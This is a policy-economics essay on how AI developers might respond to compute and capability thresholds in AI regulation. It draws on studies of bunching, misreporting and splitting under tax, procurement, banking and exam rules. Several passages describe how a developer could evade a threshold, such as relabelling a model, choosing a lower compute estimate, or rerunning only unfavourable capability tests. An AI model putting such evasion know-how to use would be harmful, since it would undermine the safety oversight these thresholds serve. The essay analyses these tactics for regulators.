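The largest developers' indifference to a compute threshold can be an advantage. Legislators who mainly want safeguards on the most powerful models get them without changing the plans of the companies that train those models.

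Capability thresholds are different because the leading companies reach them first. A leader whose new model is only slightly above a threshold has a small d, however much compute it used. Its k is likely to be high, but so is F if crossing means delaying its most valuable product. Suppose k is 5,000, d is 0.1 on some scale of ability, and F is $60 million because the safeguards would delay release. Holding back would cost $50 million, so the leader would stay below the threshold, but it would cross if F were $40 million.

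The calculation also assumes that a developer can stay below the threshold only by making a less capable model. If it can instead relabel the model or change how it is tested, it keeps the model's full value and pays only for the lawyers or testers. Slemrod has proposed that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of transactions, then by changing their accounting, and least by changing how much they work and save. If AI developers behave similarly, the calculation will understate how many try to avoid a threshold, particularly when they assess their own models.

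The simple model also leaves out growth. If a developer's preferred compute triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, its plans will pass through a range of 0.1 powers of ten in about two and a half months, so the threshold only delays crossing. A Finnish study of a payroll tax that depended on company size, *Sääntelykynnykset yritysten kasvun esteenä* ("Regulatory thresholds as a barrier to company growth"), found a much more lasting effect. The tax threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18% and lowered the affected firms' employment, capital and value added by 10%. Conventional estimates had suggested almost no effect.

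One plausible reason is that a firm growing in small steps must pass the threshold before it is large enough for crossing to be worthwhile. An AI start-up could be in this position if it needs income from a medium-sized model to pay for a large one. A leading developer with enough money can go straight to the large model.

### When sharp lines are worth having

The economic case for regulating small firms more lightly is that larger firms can often comply more cheaply for their size. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modeled regulators that use taxes to reduce harm to others, where collecting the taxes imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. They showed that when compliance has these economies of scale, tiered rules, which have lighter requirements for smaller firms, may be "Pareto-superior" to uniform ones in certain circumstances, meaning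 that they can make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

Their result supports having tiers but not any particular threshold. Kaplow objects that they assume the government can observe a firm's type. An AI regulator can observe a developer's compute but not how much the developer would gain from more of it. Without knowing k, the regulator cannot predict which developers will shrink.

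Kaplow drops that assumption in his own model. He assumes that all output causes some harm, and that regulated output causes less harm per unit. A firm that shrinks to escape the rule produces less, but without safeguards, so total harm can rise or fall.

In the earlier example, a developer that wants 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP is indifferent between crossing the threshold and cutting its run to 10^25, because its profit is the same either way. Society's gain or loss therefore depends only on the danger. If danger rose in proportion to compute, the smaller run would reduce it by about 21%. If the safeguards required above the threshold removed half the danger, the full-size run would protect the public much better, and the developer's incentive to shrink would be too strong. The incentive would be too weak if the safeguards removed only a tenth, because the smaller run would then be safer.

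Kaplow also shows that a rule can be worthwhile even if every firm shrinks and none has to comply, because lower output reduces harm. High compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold, and it may be best to have no exemption. Raising the threshold saves compliance costs for firms that cut output to stay below it, but they lose the profits on that output. For a firm on the margin between shrinking and complying, the two amounts cancel out.

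These conclusions are a reason not to set a threshold by looking only at what small companies can afford. They are harder to apply to AI in detail, because no one knows how danger changes with compute, and a slightly smaller model may be just as useful to an attacker.

Slemrod's main warning is that thresholds create uneven incentives. The American tax on cars with poor fuel economy falls in steps as miles per gallon increase. He describes a study he co-authored, which found that the steps gave an average subsidy of $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, when the best smooth subsidy would have been $800. Manufacturers had far too much incentive to make a tiny improvement if a car was just short of a step, and almost none if it was far from one. A compute threshold creates similarly uneven incentives, since a company planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a strong reason to cut back and one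 planning to use 9 × 10^25 has none.

He concludes that notches are worse than smooth rules unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice. Both exceptions could apply to AI. A single compute figure is easy to remember and check, and some duties, such as requiring two people to authorise access to model weights, have no halfway version.

A sharp threshold also changes who has a reason to argue. Slemrod compares it to grading students with a few letters instead of a score out of 100. Every student has a reason to argue for another mark when graded out of 100, but only those near a boundary do when graded by letter, and they argue harder. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether AI had doubled its rate of progress was similar, because the competing estimates were so close to a twofold increase.

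The case for sharp lines, or notches, is stronger when a government has few tools. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) shows that notches are then generally part of the best tax system available, even though they encourage companies to design products around the rules. Slemrod's review mentions a three-wheeled Indonesian motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers, which manufacturers developed because motorcycles were taxed less than cars. An AI equivalent could be a model that uses little training compute but reasons for a long time when run.

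Lawyers often describe the choice as between rules and standards. As Kaplow (2012) defines them in *General Characteristics of Rules*, lawmakers decide what a rule requires when they issue it, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires after people have acted. California's 10^26 threshold is a rule, and a duty to take "reasonable" precautions would be a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the earlier article that developed this view, separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. It may be only simple rules that cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones, though people often make this criticism of rules in general. A legislature could keep a compute threshold and add exceptions in advance, such as one for models that only forecast the weather.

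In Kaplow's analysis, rules are preferable when people can easily find out what they require, because people are then more likely to follow them. The same certainty helps a developer avoid a duty. The developer can aim for 99% of a known threshold, whereas under a standard it would have to guess how much caution a court would later demand. But if the precautions a standard requires depend on their cost, a developer can exaggerate that cost.

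Weisbach (1999) argues in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* that very similar cases will fall on both sides wherever the line is, and that people will change their behaviour to reach the cheaper side. He concludes that lawmakers should stop searching for the true meaning of a category and choose the line that causes the least waste.

His main example is how the United States decided whether to tax a business as a corporation or a partnership. The old test used four features that supposedly distinguished the two, such as centralised management and unlimited life. Businesses paid lawyers and accountants to rearrange these features and got the lower tax with little real change. In the 1990s the Treasury replaced the test with one based mainly on whether investors could trade the business's shares publicly, which was much harder to avoid.

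By this reasoning, a legislature should compare possible measures and cutoffs by how developers would respond to each, rather than spend long on what a "frontier model" really is. Weisbach was writing about taxes that raise revenue, where a change in behaviour is usually a loss. But a developer that makes its AI model less dangerous to stay below a threshold has done what the public wanted, so only changes that leave the danger in place count as waste.

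## Measuring how many stay just below: firms, taxpayers, cars and AI models

Economists use bunching estimation to measure the cluster that a notch leaves just below a threshold and the gap it leaves just above. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) adapted the method to notches using Pakistani tax records. It was published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. Other economists have looked for similar clusters among French employers, American listed companies and Japanese cars. All of these studies covered far more cases than there are large AI models.

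### Comparing the data with a smooth curve

Suppose a tax jumps for anyone who earns more than $100,000. An economist groups taxpayers into narrow bands of income, called bins, and counts the people in each. The jump should have little effect on people whose incomes are far from $100,000, so the economist fits a smooth curve to the counts in their bins and extends it across the bins near the threshold to estimate how many people each would have held without the jump.

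The table shows an invented result.

| Income | Predicted by the curve | Actual count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98,000–99,000 | 102 | 112 | +10 |
| $99,000–100,000 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| $100,000–101,000 | 98 | 49 | −49 |
| $101,000–102,000 | 96 | 64 | −32 |
| $102,000–103,000 | 94 | 80 | −14 |
| $103,000–104,000 | 92 | 87 | −5 |

The bins below the threshold hold 100 more people than the curve predicts, and the bins above it hold 100 fewer. These totals should match if the extra people came from just above the threshold. The start of the cluster is usually easy to see, but the end of the shortage is harder to see because the shortage fades gradually. In the procedure Waseem describes in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, the economist leaves out more and more bins above the threshold and refits the curve each time, until the shortage equals the excess.

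The excess also shows how far people moved:

excess ≈ height of the curve × distance moved

The curve's height here is about 100 people per $1,000 of income, so an excess of 100 people corresponds to a distance of $1,000. The excess is as large as it would be if everyone who would have earned up to $1,000 above the threshold had moved below it, and no one else had.

Some people would have gained by moving but did not. Suppose that anyone earning between $100,000 and $101,000 would take home more by earning exactly $100,000. That bin should be empty, but it holds 49 of the 98 people predicted. These 49 may not have noticed the threshold, or may be unable to change their hours. If the same obstacles held back half the people further up, then without those obstacles the excess would have been 200 and the distance $2,000. The point where the counts rejoin the curve gives an upper estimate, because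 the most responsive people gave up as much as $4,000.

These estimates assume that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. That assumption often fails at round numbers. Many self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in even thousands of rupees, and the tax thresholds were also round numbers, so part of each cluster would have existed anyway. Waseem allowed for this by measuring the clusters at similar round numbers that were not thresholds. A separate analysis covered only the roughly 40% of self-employed filers who did not round.

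The adjustment for obstacles requires the stronger assumption that these obstacles are equally common throughout the range from which people move. Waseem expects obstacles to hold back more people further up that range, where moving below the threshold brings a smaller gain, so the adjusted figure is probably too low.

The data may not show a gap above the threshold even when many taxpayers have moved below it. If the number of taxpayers was already falling as income rose, the shortage may appear only as a flat stretch above the threshold.

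The answer depends more on assumptions for some groups than for others. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) studied clusters created by the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low-paid workers. Their estimates were robust for unmarried self-employed people but varied with the assumptions used for married ones.

### How strongly taxpayers responded

Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, and that rate rose at each threshold. When income went from 500,000 to 500,001 rupees, a self-employed person owed 12,500 rupees more and a wage earner owed 5,000 more. Waseem analysed about four million returns for the tax years 2006 to 2009.

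Among self-employed people who did not round, the excess at the thresholds between 300,000 and 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the curve. The shortage ended about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each threshold, so the most responsive people cut their reported income by around 10%. Yet between 51% and 86% of the people who would have been better off just below the threshold stayed above it, giving up about 2.5% of their gross income.

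Wage earners responded much less, partly because their thresholds were smaller. Their excess was 30% to 80% of the curve's height, and as many as 90% of those who would have gained by moving did not move. Waseem estimates that the clusters would have been ten times larger without obstacles to moving.

Some people seem not to have understood the tax. Roughly 15% to 30% of those who would have gained by earning less calculated a tax bill that did not match their reported income, compared with 5% to 10% of people in the clusters. Over the four years, the share who lost money by staying just above a threshold fell and the share in the clusters rose. A study done soon after a new threshold takes effect may therefore underestimate how many people will eventually stay below it.

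A notch can produce large clusters like these even among people who would barely react to an ordinary change in tax rates. Waseem's lower estimates of the underlying sensitivity to tax were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for the self-employed. At 0.1, a worker who could keep 10% more of each extra rupee would earn only 1% more.

### Whether size changed or only the report

Tax returns show what people reported, which may differ from what they earned. Kleven and Waseem could check this for wage earners, because employers also reported what they paid. They compared the clusters in taxable income with those in employer-reported wages and judged that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. They couldn't do the same check for the self-employed, who had no employer to report their income.

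Pakistan also had a threshold based on the share of income from self-employment. Anyone who got at least half their income that way paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, a difference that averaged six percentage points among people with both wages and self-employment income. Waseem found many more people than expected with a self-employment share just under 50%, and far fewer above. It isn't clear from the data whether they relabelled some of their income as wages or did less self-employed work.

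A small cluster of taxpayers also reported exactly 50%, which put them on the higher-tax side. Waseem suggests that they may have reported equal amounts because they did not know the true split, or may not have realised that exactly half counted as self-employed.

Researchers can sometimes work out what changed from the size of the incentive. Most Pakistani companies paid either 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their sales, whichever was higher. The two amounts were equal when reported profits were 1.43% of sales. Below that, exaggerating costs no longer reduced a company's tax. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis shows a large cluster of companies at 1.43%, which disappeared in 2008 when the government removed the tax on sales. In 2010, after the government had raised the tax on sales to twice its original rate, the cluster was at 2.86%.

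A cluster that follows the threshold like this almost certainly comes from the rule. Waseem concludes that the companies had mainly changed what they reported. Changes in production are an unlikely explanation, because switching between the two taxes barely altered how much a company gained by producing more. Without false reports, the clusters would require output to change by between 15% and 133% for every 1% change in the reward for production. Smaller companies and retailers, which leave less of a paper trail, clustered more than others.

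Researchers disagree about whether French firms have really stayed small. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, share profits with staff, and report its labour contracts to the authorities every month. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

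They used a power law as their smooth curve, which means the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time size doubles, about 71% in their estimates. The actual counts rose above the curve from around 46 employees, peaked at 49 and then dropped sharply. The shortage was deepest up to about 59 employees, but the counts at larger sizes never returned to the level predicted from the smaller firms.

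Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size from one year to the next (about 12%) than firms with 47 (4%). Firms just below 50 were unusually productive for their size, which Garicano and colleagues interpret as a sign that good firms had held back from growing. But underreporting could produce the same pattern, because a firm with 52 workers that reports 49 appears to produce more per worker than it does.

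Employers reported the headcounts in these records themselves. When Garicano and colleagues used separate records of individual workers, the drop at 50 was less clear, and it was weaker still when they counted part-time workers as fractions of full-time ones. Their cost estimates from the two sets of records were still similar. They doubted that false reports could explain much, because employers who lied risked large fines and prison.

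Later work challenges that view. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* reports that the peak at 49 and the lasting drop above it appear in employers' tax declarations, but not in firm sizes calculated from individual social security records. It concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number of employees they declare. A policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, reaches a similar conclusion.

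A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees and one that employs 55 but reports 49 add equally to the cluster in the tax records. The difference matters when assessing the rule because the first firm produces less than it could, while the second may produce as much as before, but its workers do not get their works council.

### From a cluster to a cost

Economists can infer the cost of crossing a threshold from a cluster just below it only if they also know how costly it is to stay below. Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the French duties from the whole distribution of firm sizes. The permanent drop in the number of larger firms implied a cost for every worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. That cost alone would have produced a larger cluster, so they inferred a one-off saving that partly offset it. They suggest that collecting the required information may have helped firms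 to run more efficiently. After this saving, a firm reaching 50 employees faced a cost of about 21% of one worker's annual wages, and each further employee added 2.3%.

The estimate depends heavily on how much a firm gains by growing. Garicano and colleagues took that figure from earlier research and tried several values.

| Extra output when a firm doubles its workforce | Estimated cost, as a tax on labour |
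|---|---|
| 41% | 5.9% |
| 74% (their main assumption) | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.7% |
| 87% | 0.7% |

The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest, although all four use the same counts of firms. If firms gain a lot by growing, even a small tax on labour keeps many workers out of the most efficient firms, so a small cost is enough to explain the missing large firms.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce French GDP by 3.4% and employment by about 140,000 jobs. Much of this loss comes from France's minimum wage and strong unions, which prevent wages from falling enough to offset the cost of the rules. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the cost of complying. Only 0.02% of GDP would be lost because workers were in the wrong firms.

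The 1.3% figure leaves out any benefit from compliance. If workers valued the works councils and safety committees, the loss would be smaller. Garicano and colleagues argue that workers would then accept lower pay at firms with more than 50 employees, but they found no drop in wages there. They acknowledge that this wage test misses benefits to others, such as lower public health costs if safety committees prevent accidents.

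Two studies of American securities rules interpret clusters of companies just below a threshold differently. Many disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, passes a threshold. In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant clusters just below three major thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they compared the distribution of company sizes with that in the years before the rules took effect. This is a stronger design than fitting a curve to a single period because it identifies clusters that already existed and so cannot come from the rules.

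In their working paper, Ewens and colleagues estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. They also estimated that the rules do more to discourage private companies from listing than to make public ones delist, but explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of public companies. A company that stays private because of the rules has no public float, so it would not appear in the clusters.

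*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examined the $75 million threshold and found no cluster of firms just below it in 1993–2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. A modest cluster appeared in 2003–2009 and had almost vanished by 2010–2015. Averaging all the years after the Act would have hidden that change.

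The study on the $75 million threshold casts doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden, but it includes the caveat that no one can directly observe what companies spend to keep their float down. The 4.1% figure therefore depends on what Ewens and colleagues assumed about this spending, as well as on the number of companies just below each threshold.

In Japan, heavier cars had to meet a less demanding fuel-economy standard, which fell in steps as weight rose. A manufacturer could therefore ease its obligations by adding just enough weight to reach the next step. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that manufacturers actually made cars heavier in response. The data covered ten years and two changes to the rules, according to E2e's *Working Papers*.

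In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee reported that 10% of vehicles clustered at the weight thresholds. They estimated that the extra weight harmed other people, for example in crashes with lighter cars, and put the cost at about $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year. Those figures imply about 470,000 affected cars a year.

The reported weights of these cars were correct, but the rule still encouraged a change that worked against its purpose, because weight only determined which standard applied. Training compute has a similar role in AI law, so an accurate compute figure does not show that a developer's response to the threshold made anyone safer.

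### Trying the method on AI models

None of these studies covers AI. To apply the method to the European Union's threshold, an economist would group models into bins by training compute, fit a curve to the number of models in bins far from 10^25 FLOP, and check whether there are more models just below the threshold than the curve predicts. Because training compute varies so much between models, the bins would need to be equally wide on a logarithmic scale. With bins 0.1 wide on a base-10 scale, the bin just below the threshold would run from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and the bin just above it from 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

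Few models would fall in those bins. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 53 released models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the bin just above the threshold would hold about five, whereas Waseem could count thousands of taxpayers.

Suppose that 12 models are close to the threshold and six would be expected on each side, but nine are below and three above. Half the models expected above the threshold seem to be missing, which would be a very strong response. But even if the threshold had no effect, and each model was equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more would be below it about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be under 5% before they rule out luck.

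At least ten of 12 models would have to be below the threshold to pass that test. The table shows how often a real response would be large enough to detect.

| Models near the threshold | Number needed below it | Chance of detection if half the models that belong above shrink | Chance of detection if a quarter shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 39% | 11% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% | 18% |
| 30 | 20 | 89% | 39% |

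If developers shrank a quarter of the models they would otherwise have trained just above the threshold, a study of 12 models would fail to detect it almost nine times out of ten. Finding no significant cluster would therefore be very weak evidence that the threshold hadn't changed anyone's plans. Wider bins would include more models, but also more that the threshold was unlikely to affect.

These calculations assume that each model's compute is known, but many developers do not publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Suppose their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, with errors normally distributed on a log scale. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then appear above the threshold 47% of the time and in the correct bin only 13% of the time.

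Errors of this size can hide even a large cluster. Garicano and colleagues simulated the French data with different amounts of error in the headcounts. The cluster was easy to see when the typical error was about 16%, but almost impossible to see at 65%.

The European Commission could get better figures than outsiders, but the 30% error it allows in providers' estimates is wider than the bin. It could detect a shortage of models above the threshold from the notifications it receives, but to look for an excess just below, it would have to request records from developers that had no duty to notify it. Reported estimates could also cluster just below the threshold if developers near it chose the lower of two acceptable estimates, even if no one had trained a smaller model.

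Models could also cluster just below 10^25 FLOP because several developers chose convenient round numbers, even if none were avoiding the threshold. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and training one with 70 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24.

Waseem compared each threshold with similar round numbers, and Ewens and colleagues looked at the years before a rule. Neither comparison would help much with AI. So few models are near any other round figure that their number would be just as subject to chance, and earlier years had even fewer large models. Developers also use more compute each year, so a difference between two periods could come from ordinary growth. A change in the EU's threshold would be a better test, because a cluster caused by the old threshold should move to the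 new one, as it did among Pakistani companies.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to regulation to train a smaller model. It costs less to run and answers faster, and the developer may have chips for only a limited time. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which the company had released earlier in 2025. Much of OpenAI's progress at the time came from post-training and reasoning. An outsider who saw only the drop in compute might have mistaken this change of method for an attempt to avoid regulation.

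With so few models near the threshold, a regulator would learn more by examining each one than by testing for a cluster. The most useful evidence would be the developer's plans from before and after it considered the law. If a company had planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cut the run to 9.8 × 10^24 after its lawyers explained the duties, its documents would provide evidence of why it made the cut, which 12 compute estimates could not.

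## Misreporting, splitting and self-graded tests under other threshold rules

People can get below a threshold while carrying on as before, either by splitting what the rule counts or by recording a lower number, as did the French employers who declared 49 workers but employed more. Other cases come from tax, procurement, banking and school exams. In several, the authorities later changed the rule, so researchers could see whether the behaviour changed too.

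### Dividing a company

Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally owed the tax it had collected from customers minus the tax it had paid to suppliers. Companies with annual sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could skip the second calculation and assume that taxed purchases made up 80% of their sales. As Onji (2006) explains in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, this gave a hidden subsidy to any small company that bought less than that:

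annual gain = tax rate × sales × (value added − 20%)

Value added is the share of sales that a company does not spend on taxed purchases. It was about 35% for the average manufacturer, so a manufacturer with sales just under 500 million yen gained about 2.25 million yen a year (3% × 500 million × 15%), or $15,000. A manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yen gained nothing, but if it split into two equal companies just under the threshold, together they would gain about 4.5 million yen a year.

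Onji cites a newspaper report that one producer of television advertisements split itself into four companies. A trucking group called S-Line founded a new subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new subsidiary had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing one, and the two had combined sales of 529 million yen.

Onji measured how common this was using a survey of corporate groups headed by listed companies, which covered about 14,800 corporations a year. Between 1988 and 1990, the share of corporations with sales of around 475 million yen rose by 15.5%, and the share with sales well above the 500 million yen threshold fell. Changes in the companies' age, industry and workforce explained almost none of the shift at the threshold. The same tests showed no significant shift between 1998 and 2000, when the threshold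 was no longer at that level. Onji's published article (2009) also reports a cluster just below the threshold.

A cluster could also come from companies that had stopped growing, so Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. The estimates imply that tax was the reason for 10.7% to 12.7% of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Annual gains of $10,000 to $25,000 per company were enough to prompt this, at least for the smaller groups. Much of the response came within 18 months of the law taking effect. However, industries with more to gain did not show a clearly larger shift in company sizes, perhaps because their businesses were harder to divide.

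Japan had a rule against splitting that could treat a new company as part of its parent, but only if the parent had founded it with assets other than cash and related parties held most of the shares. A group could therefore avoid the rule by paying for the new company's shares in cash. Even when the rule applied, a subsidiary in a different industry became separate for tax purposes in later years.

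The splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 3.4% of the revenue it lost by favouring small businesses. Most of the rest went to companies that would have qualified without splitting. The exemption itself therefore cost far more than the avoidance, although avoidance was common among the groups in the survey.

California and New York count affiliates' revenue together, and this rule is harder to escape than Japan's because it applies however the owners set up the companies. Training compute is harder to divide than sales, because splitting a company's sales between two companies leaves the total unchanged, while splitting compute between two separately trained models usually makes both weaker than one model trained with all of it. An AI developer gains from splitting compute only if it can combine the separate work into one strong model.

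### Lowering an estimate

In July 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies avoid open auctions for contracts below new thresholds. Officials could instead invite at least five companies of their choice. The thresholds applied to a contract's anticipated value, which the officials estimated themselves before bidding began.

Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, studied more than 45,000 procurement projects from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. They counted the projects within 750,000 crowns (about $37,500) below the thresholds and compared the totals with the numbers expected from a smooth curve. They found 581 more construction projects than expected, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. Together, these extra projects made up about 11% of the projects that used the new procedure.

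Comparing the years before and after the reform also gave large estimates, though smaller ones. The number of construction projects less than 250,000 crowns below the threshold rose by 156%. The cluster stayed at the same figure in crowns until 2010 even though construction prices had risen, so the rule caused it rather than a need for projects of a particular size.

Officials could have had legitimate reasons for a low estimate, since an open auction takes time and does not always find the best builder, so Palguta and Pertold looked at who won the contracts. Czech companies could then issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so no one could trace the companies' owners. After the reform, these anonymous companies became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold. Relative to the anticipated value, their prices on these contracts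 were also 8.9 percentage points higher than those of traceable companies, a difference of 890,000 crowns on a contract with an anticipated value of 10 million.

These figures come from a draft, but Palguta and Pertold's published article (2017), *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, also reports a threefold increase. The evidence of favouritism is persuasive for construction, weaker for services and absent for goods. Anonymous companies won only 2.6% of all contracts, so most of the projects just below the thresholds went to companies with known owners. Officials may have wanted to help some of those companies, choose a reliable supplier or save themselves work.

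*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that officials in Colombia used two methods: reducing a contract's value and splitting it into several smaller contracts. An auditor can detect splitting by adding related contracts together, but this doesn't reveal when a single contract's value has been reduced.

Like the Czech officials, AI developers themselves estimate the number that determines which rules apply to them, in their case by forecasting the compute for a training run. But an EU provider must keep tracking its compute after the forecast, whereas a Czech official's estimate no longer mattered once the invitations had gone out.

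Palguta and Pertold's test for motives has no close equivalent in AI. They could infer something about motives from who won because an honest official should gain nothing from a low estimate. An AI developer, however, saves money if its model stays below a threshold, whether or not its estimate was honest.

### Structuring cash deposits and proving intent

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Criminals avoided the reports by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, and in 1986 Congress made this "structuring" a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report, whether or not the money came from a crime.

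The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes one such case. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but not a cashier's check from a bank. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

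Ratzlaf admitted he had done this to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The ban already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" would have added nothing on the government's reading.

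The government had argued that no ordinary person would structure cash innocently. The majority disagreed, giving the example of a shop owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court also cited an 1862 tax on cheques for $20 or more, which a careful person could avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

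According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew about the ban. People already convicted asked the courts to reconsider. Congress responded within nine months by removing the word "willfully" for structuring offences. Since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the person acted to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

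Congress made the ban easier to enforce by accepting that it would also cover people like the shop owner, whose money was lawful. That is a serious drawback in a criminal law, but it would be less serious in a rule that only disregarded the split and required the report anyway.

Ignorance of the law would be a poor defence for a large AI developer, which employs lawyers and publishes documents about its legal duties. Proving that it meant to stay below the threshold would be harder than proving Ratzlaf's purpose, because developers often have ordinary reasons to train a smaller model, while few people have an ordinary reason to pay one debt with checks from several banks.

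A ban on staying below a threshold to avoid its obligations would also prohibit some real restraint. Ratzlaf moved the same amount of money in smaller pieces, so forbidding that prevented nothing useful, but a developer with the same purpose may train a less dangerous model.

### Companies below the filing threshold

The United States has required companies to notify the government before large mergers since 1976. Before that, some companies avoided scrutiny through what Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) calls "midnight mergers". In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold to $50 million in assets, up from $10 million according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), or $15 million according to Truth on the Market.

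In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the mergers that no longer required notification. Investigations of them fell to almost zero. Mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to interest the authorities, rose sharply, but other mergers of the same size did not. A stronger economy should have increased both kinds. Wollmann concludes that practically all of the extra mergers between competitors happened because companies expected less scrutiny.

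This could have happened even if the chance of an investigation was low. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that in 2020 the authorities investigated 169 of 1,637 notified mergers, including about 8.4% of those up to $50 million above the threshold. These figures are from much later, but they suggest that even a chance of about one in twelve may discourage some companies from attempting a merger.

The American Economic Association estimates that the change made more than $50 billion of output more concentrated over ten years. As Truth on the Market's title suggests, that does not establish how much customers lost. Two funeral homes in one town might raise their prices after merging, or they might cut their costs.

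These companies merged openly, falsified nothing, and had no duty to tell the government. Raising an AI compute threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable would carry the same risk. It would remove paperwork for models that developers were going to train anyway, but it could also encourage projects that they would not have started if they had expected questions from regulators.

A government might not notice the difference. Wollmann could still count the exempt mergers and compare them with mergers between companies that did not compete. Outsiders may never learn of an AI model that a company uses only internally, and there is no obvious group of models for comparison whose developers would not care about scrutiny. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, but only if it finds out about them.

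### Exams graded by the students' own teachers

Students in New York State must pass the Regents Examinations to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the important cutoffs were 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school graded the exams, including the essays and other open questions.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined New York City school records covering about 1.1 million students. They found too few scores just below each cutoff and too many just above. Students could not have aimed for these scores, because only graders had the charts that converted raw marks into final ones. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, which amounted to about 6% of all the exams.

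State rules had made manipulation easier by requiring schools to grade mathematics and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. The rule was meant to improve accuracy, but it gave teachers a second look only at students who had narrowly failed. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began grading the exams at a few central sites.

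A developer could introduce the same bias into capability tests by repeating only those with an unwelcome result. In the earlier example of a model with a true level of 55 and a threshold of 50, a single test was wrong 16% of the time. If the developer repeats the test whenever the score is above 50, and accepts the second result if it is below 50, the chance of error rises to 29%. If it instead always runs two tests and averages them, the chance falls to 8%. The developer can truthfully say that it double-checked its results under either procedure.

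Teachers may manipulate scores for reasons other than money. Dee and colleagues found manipulation in every school, from 24% of near-miss scores at the 10th-percentile school to almost 60% at the 90th. Teachers' performance pay and schools' ratings did not explain the pattern. Much depended on which teachers graded an exam, and Dee and colleagues think that many wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. But an earlier study they cite found cheating in about 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms, and the frequency of cheating responded strongly to small changes in teachers' incentives.

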